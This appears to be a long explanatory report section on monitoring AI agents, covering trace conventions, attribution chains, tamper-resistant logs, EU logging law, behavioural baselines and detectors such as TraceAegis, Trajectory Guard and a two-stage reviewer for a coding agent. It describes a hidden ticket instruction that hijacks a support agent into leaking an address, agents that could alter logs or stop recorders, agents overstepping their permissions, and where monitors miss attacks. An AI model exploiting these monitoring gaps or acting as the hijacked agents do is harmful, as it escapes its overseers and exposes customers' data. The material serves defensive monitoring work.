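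Message text is not recorded by default because it often contains personal data. The details of tool calls are also left out, so the trace would show that the support agent used the lookup tool twice but not that the second lookup was for customer 1182. A count of lookups is enough to reveal a bulk theft but not a single prying lookup. The conventions also list no field for the person or system the agent is acting for, so the shop would have to add one.

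OpenTelemetry still gives the conventions "Development" status, which means they may change. Wang (2026), writing for the software vendor TrueFoundry, reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from there by 21 August. The newer text adds spans for planning and workflows. Companion conventions cover the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools, and let a trace continue from the agent into the tool's server.

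Suppliers have adopted the format unevenly. Groves (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, ranked software libraries that produce these records. Some converted the standard fields into their own before passing them on, one family sent every number as text, and one attached tool calls to the parent span instead of giving each call its own span. Groves, an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, warns that a mismatched field name produces a zero on the dashboard instead of an error. An alert rule that counts `execute_tool` spans would never fire for an agent whose software does not produce them. Groves recommends inspecting the raw output instead of trusting a supplier's claim of compatibility.

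Some programs produce no such records. For these, OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0.0 of a tool in October that observes running Linux programs without changes to their source code. Like AgentSight, the tool uses eBPF.

### Who acted, and for whom

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends an identifier for each running agent, not just for each type of agent, so that agents sharing an account can be told apart. Forty copies of a support agent, for example, would appear in the log under forty different names.

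*SARC* (2026) proposes that every entry list the whole chain, from the person who made the request through each agent in turn, rather than just the agent and its user. The entry would also name the agent that chose the action, the agent that carried it out, the tool, and the rules that software checked along the way. It would include the permissions in force, which are only those that every member of the chain holds. The shop could then tell a lookup that Maria made herself from one that an agent made for her.

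Chains get longer when agents start other agents. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes agent A handing a task to agent B, which fetches sensitive data from an outside service. The log records B's request but not that A started the task. The paper proposes measuring attribution completeness, the share of actions whose full chain an investigator can recover. If an investigator can trace 900 of the shop's 1,000 daily lookups to a ticket or an employee, but the other 100 only to an agent, completeness is 90%.

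*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample record that would close this gap. The record names the calling agent and the agent it called, and includes separate identifiers for the whole workflow, the task and the parent task that started it. An investigator can follow the parent identifiers from the lookup back to the original request if every agent along the way wrote its record.

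When a task passes between companies, the records usually no longer show who authorised each action. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that OAuth, the usual standard for letting a program act on a user's behalf, works well for a single handover. But once the agent hands the task on to a second and a third agent, the paper says, the question of who authorised the final action "has no answer in any production system". The companies' logs are little help, because no standard makes them consistent enough to match.

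Even complete traces may not show whose authority an agent used. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) defines a delegation as a grant of authority that can outlive any single run. It proves that audit logs and causal traces cannot, in general, establish which actions belonged to the same delegation. Suppose Maria authorises the agent on Monday to handle complaints about a faulty kettle, and a colleague authorises it on Tuesday to contact customers about late deliveries. On Wednesday the agent writes to someone whose faulty kettle also arrived late. The trace shows that a ticket started the run, which is true under either authorisation. Attaching a delegation identifier to each action would show whose authority the agent used.

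Some agents exist for only a few seconds. A main agent may start a helper for one subtask, and by the time an analyst opens the alert, the helper's program, its temporary credential and perhaps its virtual machine are gone. If the machine is gone, any logs stored only there are lost, and another program may already be using its network address. The helper's records therefore have to be sent to another system while it runs, and whatever started it has to log which credential it received and for which task. The helper also has no past behaviour for the analyst to compare with these records.

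### Visibility into AI Agents

Much of this vocabulary goes back to *Visibility into AI Agents*, a 2024 paper by Alan Chan and co-authors. In a summary of the paper, Chan explains three measures, mainly for deployers, the companies that run agents for users. Deployers are the focus because they usually have access to all of an agent's inputs and outputs.

Agent identifiers show people and programs that they are dealing with an agent. For example, when an agent makes a payment, its deployer could send the bank a unique identifier and evidence that the agent meets certain security standards. The bank could then refuse the payment or check it more carefully.

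In real-time monitoring, people or software watch an agent while it works, for example by flagging payments above a certain amount for the user to review. Chan notes that this works best when someone can assess the flagged action quickly, and so suits clear rule violations.

Activity logs preserve an agent's inputs and outputs because people may not recognise harm until long afterwards. Chan suggests separate logs of the agent's memory and reasoning to help explain malfunctions, and logs of its tool use to trace its effects on other people.

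Activity logs have since spread most widely. According to OpenTelemetry, the widely used coding assistants VS Code Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can export records of their activity. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that the certification standard AIUC-1 requires a log of the full chain of agent actions. Official bodies, including the Australian Signals Directorate, now advise live monitoring.

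Identifiers are less developed, and NIST is still collecting comments for its project on agent identity. Part of the idea has become law in the EU. The transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act, which include telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt. Such a notice helps the customer who receives the support agent's email, but it doesn't give a bank or a database a way to tell one agent from another. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agent products, but it doesn't register individual running agents.

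In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and Ben Chayim (2026) propose a way to trace an agent that carries no identifier. An authorised investigator places distinctive signals in material the agent will read. The company that supplies the agent's model then searches its session logs from a narrow period for those signals and finds the responsible account. Chocron and colleagues report that the method reliably found the right session in tests with messaging, web and cyber agents. It works only if the supplier cooperates and can link its logs to accounts, so it cannot trace an agent whose owner runs the model on private hardware.

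### Unregistered agents

Chan also considered people who run agents themselves, with no deployer watching. Asking these users to monitor their own agents does nothing to prevent deliberate misuse, so Chan suggested that cloud companies could investigate unusually large uses of computing power, and that services such as banks could require proof that an agent meets visibility standards before it connects.

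A company has the same problem on a smaller scale when an employee connects an unapproved agent to her own login. The company has no trace or gateway entry for the agent, and the database log shows only her name. But the network records show her laptop contacting a model provider, so the security team can compare the devices that contact such providers with its list of approved agents. The comparison produces false leads, since a person chatting with a model in a browser contacts the same providers, and it misses an agent whose model runs on the laptop.

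### Privacy and storage

A full trace of the missing-present run contains two people's names and addresses and whatever else the customer wrote. Thousands of such traces amount to a second copy of the customer database, possibly with weaker protection. For live systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends storing the text separately, under its own access controls, and keeping only a reference to it in the span. Analysts could then search the spans from every run and open the text only when they have a reason to.

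Employees have privacy interests too, because the trace includes their requests to the agent. Chan warns that whoever collects such records could use them for excessive surveillance. As one option, Chan suggests recording that an agent used a tool without recording the inputs and outputs. That protects the brother's address, but it also leaves out the customer number, and nobody can investigate the lookup without it. Separate storage seems the better compromise for an agent that handles personal records.

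A log of complete inputs takes up more space than the conversation itself because the model receives the earlier messages again at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens (a token is roughly a word or part of one), a run of 20 model calls contains about 20,000 tokens of distinct text, but the logged inputs total 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 20,000 = 210,000 tokens. Storing each message once and referring to it in later log entries avoids most of this repetition.

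Engineers who track speed and errors often save space by keeping a random sample of traces. This is a poor way to save space when the traces are needed for security. If the shop kept one trace in ten, it would have a 10% chance of keeping the run in which the agent stole 4,000 records. OpenTelemetry's recommended design for separate storage passes on the text of every run, including runs that sampling would drop.

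### Logs an agent could alter

An agent that can write to files may be able to change a log on its own machine, either on an attacker's instructions or while clearing disk space. Saltzer and Schroeder's worry about intruders who erase the evidence therefore applies to agents. The usual safeguard is to send each entry immediately to storage under a different account, which accepts new entries but no changes. Each entry can also include a hash, a short code computed from the previous entry, so that changing an old entry invalidates every later hash. Someone able to rewrite the whole log could recompute the hashes, so a copy of the latest one must be stored elsewhere.

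Recording from outside the agent's code also helps. Zheng and colleagues describe the boundaries at which AgentSight records as tamper-proof, but that holds only while the agent has no administrator rights on the machine, because an agent with those rights could stop the recorder. The logs of the database and the model provider, on machines the agent does not control, provide a check on AgentSight's records.

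To notice when logging stops without tampering, the shop can have each agent's software send a short signal every minute, even when idle, and raise an alert when the signal stops.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act contains logging duties for "high-risk" systems, but as of December 2026 these have not taken effect, so the Act does not yet oblige anyone to log an agent's activity. *Article 12* of the Act, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the organisation using the system monitor its operation.

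Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the article does not specify whether logs must include prompts, tool calls or the chain of agents behind an action.

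According to the Future of Life Institute's text, Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Organisations that use a high-risk system have the same minimum, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*, and must also monitor the system and report risks and incidents.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed them, as the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains. The adopted text from the Council of the EU (2026) sets two new dates:

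- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment, education and access to essential services;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under EU product safety law.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Developers may replace an agent's model several times a year, so how long an agent stays exempt will depend largely on whether regulators count a new model as a significant change.

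The shop's support agent would probably not be high-risk even after 2027, because answering questions about parcels is not among the listed fields. An agent that sorted the shop's job applications would be high-risk. EU data protection law already applies to both agents' logs, and it lets the shop keep customers' messages only for as long as it needs them for a specific purpose.

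## How a baseline of normal activity is built

A log entry that shows 27 tool calls in one session means little without a baseline that shows how many the agent usually makes. Researchers built the first baselines for people and then for ordinary programs, decades before AI agents existed.

### Profiles of people and programs

Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) described a general way to detect break-ins from a computer's records. The system keeps a statistical profile of each user's past activity, such as how often they log in. It compares each new record with the matching profile, updates the profile when necessary, and reports activity that departs from it. The method doesn't require knowing the attack in advance. An intruder with a stolen password passes every credential check, but probably won't open the same files at the same hours as the password's owner.

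A profile can also describe something other than a person. NIDES, a later system from the research institute SRI, learned what was normal for users, groups, remote computers and the monitored system as a whole.

In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) profiled programs by their system calls, which are requests to the operating system, for example to open or read a file. A complex program rarely repeats a whole run exactly, but over short stretches its calls come in a very consistent order. The researchers therefore recorded, for each call, which calls came one place later, two places later and so on. To check a new run, they counted the pairs of calls that were missing from this record. In their example, pairing each call with up to three calls that follow it gives 18 pairs in a run of eight calls. Replacing a single call produces four unfamiliar pairs,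 a mismatch rate of 22%.

Their main subject was sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent 112 test messages of varied length, content and routing, which produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 database entries. Almost no new patterns appeared after the first 3,000 calls. When they checked other programs against sendmail's database, using sequences of six calls, most had mismatch rates of roughly 5% to 32%. Successful attacks on sendmail had lower rates, from 0.3% to 4.2%. A forwarding loop, in which two mail accounts keep passing the same message back and forth, had a rate of 1.8%, higher than the least visible attack, although it is a configuration mistake with no attacker.

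Forrest and colleagues expected the method to work for many programs because most program code is static and makes its system calls at fixed places. An agent's tool calls have no such fixed places. The researchers also expected the method to miss an intruder who used another person's account, which matters for agents because a hijacked agent uses its own valid account. They made no provision for normal behaviour to change, and developers change agents often.

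### Whose behaviour to describe

The online shop first has to decide what its baseline describes. A profile of one agent is precise but needs enough history from that agent alone. A profile of all agents of the same type collects history faster, but an agent that serves business customers would look abnormal because it opens more accounts than the others. A profile of an employee can show that Maria has started to ask for unusual things, whichever agent she asks. A profile of the whole shop shows what a busy December looks like.

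*1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* (Rittinghouse and Huang, 2026), a conference talk given in March, describes how Salesforce, a business software company, reduces 1.8 million daily prompts to fewer than 30 alerts without reading what customers write. The prompts come from Agentforce, a platform on which Salesforce's customers build their own agents. Rittinghouse and Huang say that more than 12,000 different agents are active on it each day, across 55,000 organisations, and that no two behave identically. The system compares each session with the past behaviour of the user, the agent and the organisation, and combines the three results. It needs logs that link every action to both a user and an agent, and Salesforce's early engineering logs did not do this.

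Combining the levels is useful because a departure at one level often has an explanation at another. A bulk export may be new for the support agent but routine for the accountant who requested it. *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents*, an online reference page that draws on the talk, calls an anomaly at all three levels nearly impossible by chance. That would be true if the levels were independent. If each one wrongly flagged 1% of sessions, all three would flag the same session by chance in one session in a million. But they all measure the same session, so one long, harmless session can look unusual at every level. If the errors always coincided, the rate would be one in a hundred. The real rate lies between the two, and an organisation has to measure it.

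### What to measure

A feature is a property of the activity that the baseline describes. For the support agent, the shop could use these:

| Feature | How the shop could measure it | A change that would stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Tools used | Share of calls that go to each tool | Heavy use of a tool the agent rarely needed before |
| Order | How often one tool follows another | A customer lookup before the agent has opened any ticket |
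| Volume | Calls per session, lookups per ticket | 4,000 lookups under one ticket |
| Data touched | Number of customers, fields read in each record | Reading phone numbers when replies go by email |
| Destinations | Share of replies to addresses on file | Many replies to one unfamiliar address |

Salesforce's features mostly concern data, such as the number of database calls in a session, the proportion of the available data that the agent read, how rarely agents touch a given field, and whether the field contains personal information. The system can calculate all of these without reading prompts, which Salesforce is not allowed to inspect because they belong to customers. Without the prompts, however, it cannot check whether a lookup fits the request that led to it.

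Rittinghouse and Huang's team also tried and dropped a feature that scored the complexity of database queries. They had expected thieves to need complicated queries, but the agents write the queries themselves, so the score mostly reflected how each customer had designed its agent. The team found that plain counts of calls and of sensitive fields worked better. They also reworked the system to use one table of records instead of combining several, which cut retraining time to a third.

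Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends a broader set of features, including how many rounds of reasoning an agent needs, how often it passes a task to a person, and how many tasks it completes. These features also pick up faults unrelated to security. If the support agent suddenly hands half its tickets to staff, someone may have tampered with its instructions, but a broken lookup tool is more likely.

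### From counts to scores

Suppose that the shop has added two tools, a search of its help documentation and a bulk export that staff use for reports. The agent works in sessions of several tickets each. Over the past month a session has averaged 12 tool calls, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far values typically lie from the average) of 3. Today one session had 27 calls. Its score is the distance from the average divided by the standard deviation:

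(27 − 12) / 3 = 5

How rare such a session is depends on how session lengths are distributed. If they followed the bell-shaped normal distribution, a session at least that long would occur about once in 3.5 million. Tool-call counts seldom follow it, because most sessions are short and a few difficult ones are very long. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite standard deviation, guarantees only that at most 1/5², or 4%, of sessions lie five or more standard deviations from the average. The score is good for ranking sessions, but the shop has to check its own records to see how often harmless ones reach 5.

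The order of tool calls needs a different score. Suppose that after opening a ticket the agent searches the documentation with probability 0.7 and runs a bulk export with probability 0.0005. The surprise of a step is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability, measured in bits:

- documentation search: −log₂(0.7) ≈ 0.5 bits
- bulk export: −log₂(0.0005) ≈ 11 bits

Each extra bit of surprise means the step is half as probable. Adding up the surprise of every step gives a score for the whole run. This score grows with the run's length, so the average per step is a fairer way to compare long runs with short ones.

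Suppose that on the last day of the quarter, a ticket from the finance department asks for a bulk export for the accounts. The export scores 11 bits, the same as it would if a thief's ticket had prompted it, because the score measures only how rare the step is, and a rare step may be harmless. A more detailed baseline could separate the two cases. If half of the finance department's end-of-quarter tickets lead to an export, the legitimate one has a probability of 0.5 and scores 1 bit. But the shop would need records from several quarters to learn that.

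### How long to learn and when to update

Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, collected normal behaviour by running programs through as many ordinary uses as they could and by recording programs in live use. Staged runs contain no attacks, but they include only the situations somebody thought of. Live records include the unusual requests that real customers make, but they may also include an attack. The shop could start with a set of staged tickets and add live sessions once staff have checked them.

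AWS recommends building each agent's baseline from two to four weeks of data. Rittinghouse and Huang told security teams to expect many false alarms during about the first 14 days of a new agent's operation, and to warn analysts so that they don't lose trust in the system. These figures come from practice, and according to *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents*, no published study has established the best baseline period for different kinds of agent. Even a month of data might not include the quarter-end export.

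The number of events matters as much as the number of days. If no export has followed a ticket, the estimated probability is zero and the surprise is infinite, so it can't serve as a score. A common remedy is to add one imaginary observation of each possible next tool. With five tools and 2,000 recorded tickets, a step the agent has never taken gets a probability of 1/2,005, or about 11 bits of surprise. With only 20 recorded tickets, it gets 1/25, or 4.6 bits. A baseline built from so few tickets cannot produce high scores, because 20 tickets are weak evidence that a step is rare.

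Normal activity changes, so the baseline needs updates. Salesforce's system updates its profiles every day. AWS suggests weekly updates for agents that developers are still changing, and monthly or less frequent updates for stable agents. AWS warns that a baseline frozen at launch "will eventually flag every day as anomalous".

Frequent updates, by contrast, can hide a gradual change. If the agent's daily lookups rise by 3% a day, each day is only about 24% above the average of the previous 14, which may well be within the usual variation. After 60 days the agent is making almost six times as many lookups as at the start. The cause could be business growth or a worsening leak. The shop can guard against this by also comparing each week with a fixed period some months earlier, and having a person approve any change to that period.

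### TraceAegis

Counts and probabilities describe how often steps occur but don't show whether a step made sense after the one before it. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that learns the usual order of an agent's tool calls and the circumstances in which each sequence occurs. The detector needs only the order of the calls and each tool's input and output, all of which a gateway records, so it works without the agent's prompts or reasoning.

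One of their test agents advises patients which hospital department to visit. It extracts the symptoms from a patient's description, asks a tool for suitable departments, and fetches a checklist from each department. TraceAegis learns from this agent's normal runs in three steps:

1. It sorts the tools into levels according to their place in past runs. Tools that appear in either order, such as the orthopaedics and psychiatry checklists, share a level.
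2. It uses the levels to split each run into short units. A patient with ankle pain and anxiety produces one run but two units, one that ends at orthopaedics and one that ends at psychiatry.
3. A language model writes down the conditions for each unit and merges similar cases. If knee pain and arm pain have both led to orthopaedics, the merged rule lists both.

TraceAegis splits a new run in the same way and flags it if any unit has an unfamiliar structure. If every unit is familiar, a language model compares the run's details with the learned conditions, and TraceAegis flags the run if they don't match. A run that sends a patient with back pain to psychiatry would fail this second check even though its sequence of tools is ordinary.

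Liu and colleagues generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for the hospital agent, and the same numbers for an agent that files purchase requests at a car manufacturer. Half of the abnormal runs had unfamiliar sequences, for example after a user asked the hospital agent to search for sensitive files. The other half followed familiar sequences but had the wrong content. The researchers compared TraceAegis with the same language models judging runs without the learned rules. The false positive rates below are calculated from the published precision and detection rates, assuming the test used 300 normal and 300 abnormal runs, as the figures imply.

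| Agent and language model | Detection rate, model alone | Detection rate, TraceAegis | False positive rate, model alone | False positive rate, TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, DeepSeek-V3 | 78% | 96% | 5% | 3% |
| Hospital, GPT-OSS-120B | 78% | 97% | 2% | 8% |
| Hospital, Gemma-3-27B | 76% | 93% | 52% | 36% |
| Purchasing, DeepSeek-V3 | 76% | 93% | 4% | 7% |
| Purchasing, GPT-OSS-120B | 49% | 93% | 2% | 6% |
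| Purchasing, Gemma-3-27B | 35% | 71% | 1% | 22% |

TraceAegis caught far more abnormal runs with every model, but in four of the six cases it also raised more false alarms. The results depended heavily on the language model, and the smallest one, Gemma, wrongly flagged more than a fifth of normal runs in both tests. When runs were not split into units, the share of hospital runs that GPT-OSS-120B classified correctly fell from 95% to 42%.

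The type of abnormal run that was harder to catch depended on the agent. For the purchasing agent, TraceAegis caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences with every model, but at most 130 of the 150 familiar sequences with wrong content, and only 64 with Gemma. For the hospital agent, it did slightly better on familiar sequences than on unfamiliar ones with four of the five models. With DeepSeek-V3, for example, it caught 148 familiar sequences and 141 unfamiliar ones. A theft through the support agent would often follow a familiar sequence, because the agent's normal work is to open a ticket, look up a customer and send an email.

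The researchers also tried TraceAegis on an agent that searches for software vulnerabilities at a technology company, while the company's testers attacked it. The agent normally works through five stages, from collecting context to writing a report. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 planted deviations, or 94%, including runs in which the agent wrote its report before it had tested the program. This shows that the method can catch attacks on a working system, but Liu and colleagues give no false positive rate for this trial, so it is unclear how many alerts analysts would receive.

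All three agents follow largely set workflows, which suits a method based on recurring sequences. An agent that plans each task afresh would produce many unfamiliar units, and TraceAegis would flag them all. The runs for the hospital and purchasing agents are also artificial, so they probably vary less than real requests. Two design choices could cause trouble in long use. The comparison of details requires only one matching item in a set of conditions. TraceAegis also never discards a learned relationship between tools, so a bad sequence in the learning data would still count as normal until someone rebuilt the baseline.

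### Declared baselines

An organisation can also write down what normal activity should be. Forrest and colleagues contrasted their method with earlier work by Fink, Levitt and Ko, who specified formally which operations a program was allowed to perform. For an agent, the specification comes from its task and permissions. A declared baseline for the support agent might state that it:

- opens a ticket before it looks anyone up;
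- looks up only the sender and people the ticket mentions;
- makes no more than five lookups per ticket;
- replies only to the sender's address or an address on file;
- runs bulk exports only for the finance department in the last week of a quarter.

These statements resemble access rules, and Progent's policies for individual tasks could serve as a starting point. But activity that departs from them triggers an alert instead of being refused, so the shop can make the statements stricter. A business customer with eight accounts would trigger an alert that an analyst closes in a minute, and the customer would still get an answer.

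A declared baseline works from the agent's first day. It can include events that happen once a quarter, and an attack during the first month cannot change it. It can also expose unnecessary access that a learned baseline would include as normal. If the support agent has always read customers' phone numbers without needing them, those reads fall outside a declared list of necessary fields.

Liu and colleagues object that comprehensive rules take a lot of manual work and still leave gaps. The gaps are the more serious problem, because a declared baseline reveals only the departures that somebody thought to describe. A learned baseline might show that replies have doubled in length or that the agent has started working through customers in alphabetical order, if it measures those things. The shop would do best to declare the rules it is sure of, such as who may receive customer data, and to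 learn quantities that nobody could guess, such as the usual number of calls per session.

### What breaks a baseline

A new agent has no history, so the shop can use the baseline of a similar agent or rely on declared rules until the new agent has enough records of its own. Using another agent's baseline works well for a forty-first copy of the support agent but badly for an agent with a new job.

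Some agents run too briefly to build up a history. *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes a software company's security chief on the difficulty of auditing AI activity that lasts 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A security team can't build a baseline for one such agent, but it can build one for the agent's type, such as all helpers that a main agent starts to translate a message, if the logs record each helper's type.

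Open-ended tasks pose a different problem, because even a long history may not resemble the next request. An office assistant might summarise contracts on Monday, book flights on Tuesday and clean up a spreadsheet on Wednesday. A baseline wide enough to include all three would accept almost anything. The organisation could learn a separate baseline for each type of task, but it would then need a reliable way to classify tasks, and rare types would still have too little history.

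A change to the model or its instructions can immediately make a good baseline obsolete. Suppose a new model checks its answers more carefully, and the support agent's average rises from 12 calls a session to 18. With the old standard deviation of 3, an ordinary session now scores 2, so alerts increase although nothing is wrong. A new model might also do the same work in fewer calls, so a session with a dozen improper lookups looks average. AWS recommends displaying anomalies alongside configuration and model changes, which helps analysts recognise the cause.

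The shop can also prepare for the change by keeping a few hundred old tickets and running them through every new version of the agent before release, with the reply tool disconnected. The results would give a provisional baseline for the new version. Forrest and colleagues did something similar when they reran their standard messages for each operating system version and sendmail configuration they tried, building a separate database for each. If the model's supplier makes changes unannounced, the shop can't test them in advance, so it should at least log which model answered each request.

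Bad activity in the learning data is harder to notice, because it widens the range that counts as normal. For example, if 99 sessions average 12 calls and the agent stole 4,000 customer records in one more session, using 4,002 calls, the average of all 100 is about 52 calls and the standard deviation about 397. A later theft that takes 500 calls is then only 1.1 standard deviations above the average, compared with more than 160 for a clean baseline. One extreme session hardly changes the median, which is the middle value when sessions are sorted by number of calls, or measures of spread based on it. But the median and these measures don't help if misuse is common in the learning period. If an employee has used the agent to look up acquaintances every day since it was installed, only a declared rule or a person reading the records is likely to reveal the misuse.

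### Are agents more predictable than people?

Rittinghouse and Huang argue that agents are easier to profile than people. An agent is designed for a purpose and has a limited set of tools, so its behaviour varies less than a person's. They report that anomaly detection for an agent within its organisation produces far fewer false alarms than detection based on the user alone.

Findlay Whitelaw of the security company Exabeam takes the opposite view in *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an August 2026 opinion article in TechRadar. Most employees work regular hours from familiar places with the same few applications. But an agent may work at 3 a.m., contact dozens of services within seconds and decide for itself how to complete a task. Its permissions may also expand over time. The Australian Signals Directorate's observation that identical prompts can lead to different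 actions supports Whitelaw's view.

The two sides have different agents in mind. Many of the differences Whitelaw lists concern features designed for people, such as working hours and location, which an agent's baseline can leave out. The support agent runs at all hours, but it uses five tools in a few usual orders, and few employees are that regular. A general assistant that can browse the web, write programs and read a whole company's files has neither an employee's routines nor the narrow job of a support agent. Salesforce's experience is therefore good evidence about single-purpose agents but provides little evidence about general assistants, and the talk's comparison with users comes from a single platform.

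People can also be less regular than the argument requires. Pogorelec reports a healthcare security leader's example of an authorised user who might log in several times in three months and then not return for six months or a year. A system that treats long absences as suspicious would flag this user, even though such absences are normal for the job.

Pogorelec reports that in a 2026 survey of security professionals by the security company Abnormal AI, nearly half said their organisations were not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines for agents. About two in five said their organisations were very or extremely effective. Few answers fell in between, which is odd because organisations would normally acquire this skill gradually. Perhaps some respondents were thinking of a few narrow agents and others of general assistants. The answers are also opinions, and a team that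 has never tested its baseline with planted misuse has little basis for calling it extremely effective.

Abnormal AI has a commercial interest in the subject. *Abnormal AI Expands Detection to AI Agents and Cloud* (Blake, 2026) reports that the company extended its behavioural detection product to agents in September. The survey's finding that many organisations cannot do this themselves helps to sell the product, as does its finding that 43% of respondents expected agents to be their largest area of investment in behavioural monitoring over the next two years.

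The survey also found that about 72% of respondents thought their organisations were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities than from people. Yet 76% said they kept baselines for users' sign-ins, while only about half had them for agents. One possible explanation is that "non-human identities" include predictable service accounts, such as those that run the same backup every night, and confidence in monitoring them may not extend to agents.

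## How an action is judged suspicious

A baseline lets the shop measure how unusual an action is, but the shop still has to decide which actions should trigger an alert. Four methods are common: fixed rules for known bad actions, a threshold on distance from the baseline, a trained model that scores whole runs, and a language model that reads the trace. Suppose someone submits a ticket with a question about Christmas opening hours and a hidden request for another customer's address. The support agent answers the question, looks up customer 1182 and emails the address to a stranger. The four methods use different evidence about this run, and some would not flag it.

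### Fixed rules for known bad actions

A fixed rule compares a logged event, or a count of events, with a description of something bad and raises an alert naming the rule if they match. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes a service that largely works this way for agents on Google's platform. It lists a detector for tools that hide data inside other files. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* reports that the service also looks for connections to known malicious addresses and for reverse shells, in which a program on the machine connects to an attacker's computer and takes commands from it. A support agent has no reason to do any of this, so a match deserves attention whatever the ticket was about.

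Other Google detectors fall between a rule and a baseline. Google Cloud lists one for activity from a new part of the world and one for a dormant service account that becomes active. These detectors need a record of past activity, but only to check whether something has happened before or has happened recently.

Rules take very little computing power to run, and an analyst can see at once why one fired. Most of the effort goes into writing and updating them. They usually fail by missing behaviour that nobody has described. The opening-hours run breaks none of the rules the shop is likely to have, because it contains a single lookup and many honest customers write from unfamiliar addresses. Google's service also stores nothing about events it classifies as harmless, so an organisation that wants to reconsider them later needs its own logs.

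### A threshold on distance from the baseline

The second method raises an alert when a session's anomaly score on some feature, such as its number of tool calls, reaches a threshold. The alert can include the feature responsible, for example "27 calls, usually 12", which gives the analyst a starting point but doesn't explain why the session was unusual. The calculation takes little compute, but somebody has to maintain the baseline. This method typically fails when harmful activity resembles normal work. The opening-hours run would get a low score because one ticket, one lookup and two emails are well within the support agent's usual range.

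The threshold determines which errors the shop will make. Its sessions average 12 calls with a standard deviation of 3, so a threshold of three standard deviations above the mean flags sessions of 21 calls or more, and a threshold of five flags those of 27 or more. A theft that takes 24 calls triggers an alert only at the lower threshold, but so does every harmless session of 21 to 26 calls. Lowering the threshold can add alerts but never removes them, so it can raise both the detection rate and the false positive rate.

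Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for this trade-off in a deployed system, where a language model reviews a coding agent's actions in two stages before they run. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and errs on the side of blocking. The second stage reasons at more length about the flagged actions and clears most of the harmless ones. Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' work, 52 real actions where the agent overstepped, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders.

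| | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions flagged | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real oversteps missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data thefts missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage has much the same effect as a higher threshold, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If 10 in every 10,000 actions overstep, the second stage prevents about 810 false alarms but causes about one more overstep to be missed. That trade-off is worthwhile if the agent edits drafts, but perhaps not if it can delete a production database.

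A threshold that suits one agent may not suit another. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained a simple detector on artificial runs from four of five fields (email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks) and tested it on the fifth. At the threshold set in training, it flagged 50% to 72% of harmless runs in the new field, compared with 12% to 32% when the training had included that field. The shop would therefore have to check any ready-made threshold against its own records.

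### Trajectory Guard and whole sequences

A sequence model trained on many recorded runs learns what a sensible series of steps looks like, then gives a whole run a single score. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, January 2026) presents a small model of this type that also takes the task as input.

The normal runs came from two public collections. Galileo covers businesses such as banks and phone companies, and AgentAlign contains structured tool calls. Advani trained the model on 5,752 of these runs and kept others for tuning and testing. To produce abnormal runs, Advani had the language model GPT-5 insert one to three invalid steps into normal ones. In one example, an agent changing a customer's phone services also searches for new apps and checks when a phone mast is due for maintenance.

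The model works as follows:

1. One part turns the task into a list of 128 numbers.
2. A second part reads the steps in order and compresses the run into another 128 numbers.
3. Training brings each task's numbers closer to those of its own run and moves them away from those of other runs. A poor match in later use suggests the wrong plan for the task.
4. A third part tries to rebuild the steps from the run's 128 numbers. It has practised only on normal runs, so a large error suggests a badly formed sequence.

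Training minimises the matching error plus half the rebuilding error. Advani reports the results as F1 scores, which combine precision P and detection rate R in one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect detector has an F1 score of 1. If precision and detection rate are far apart, F1 is closer to the lower of the two. About 46% of the runs in Advani's main test were abnormal, so a detector that flagged everything would score 0.63. Two standard anomaly detectors scored lower, at 0.53 and 0.55, and a third scored 0.69.

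Trajectory Guard scored 0.88 on Galileo, 0.94 on AgentAlign and 0.92 on the two together. Advani compared it with general-purpose language models used as judges. The false positive rates below are approximate because they are calculated from the published precision and detection rates.

| Detector | Detection rate | False positive rate | F1 | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
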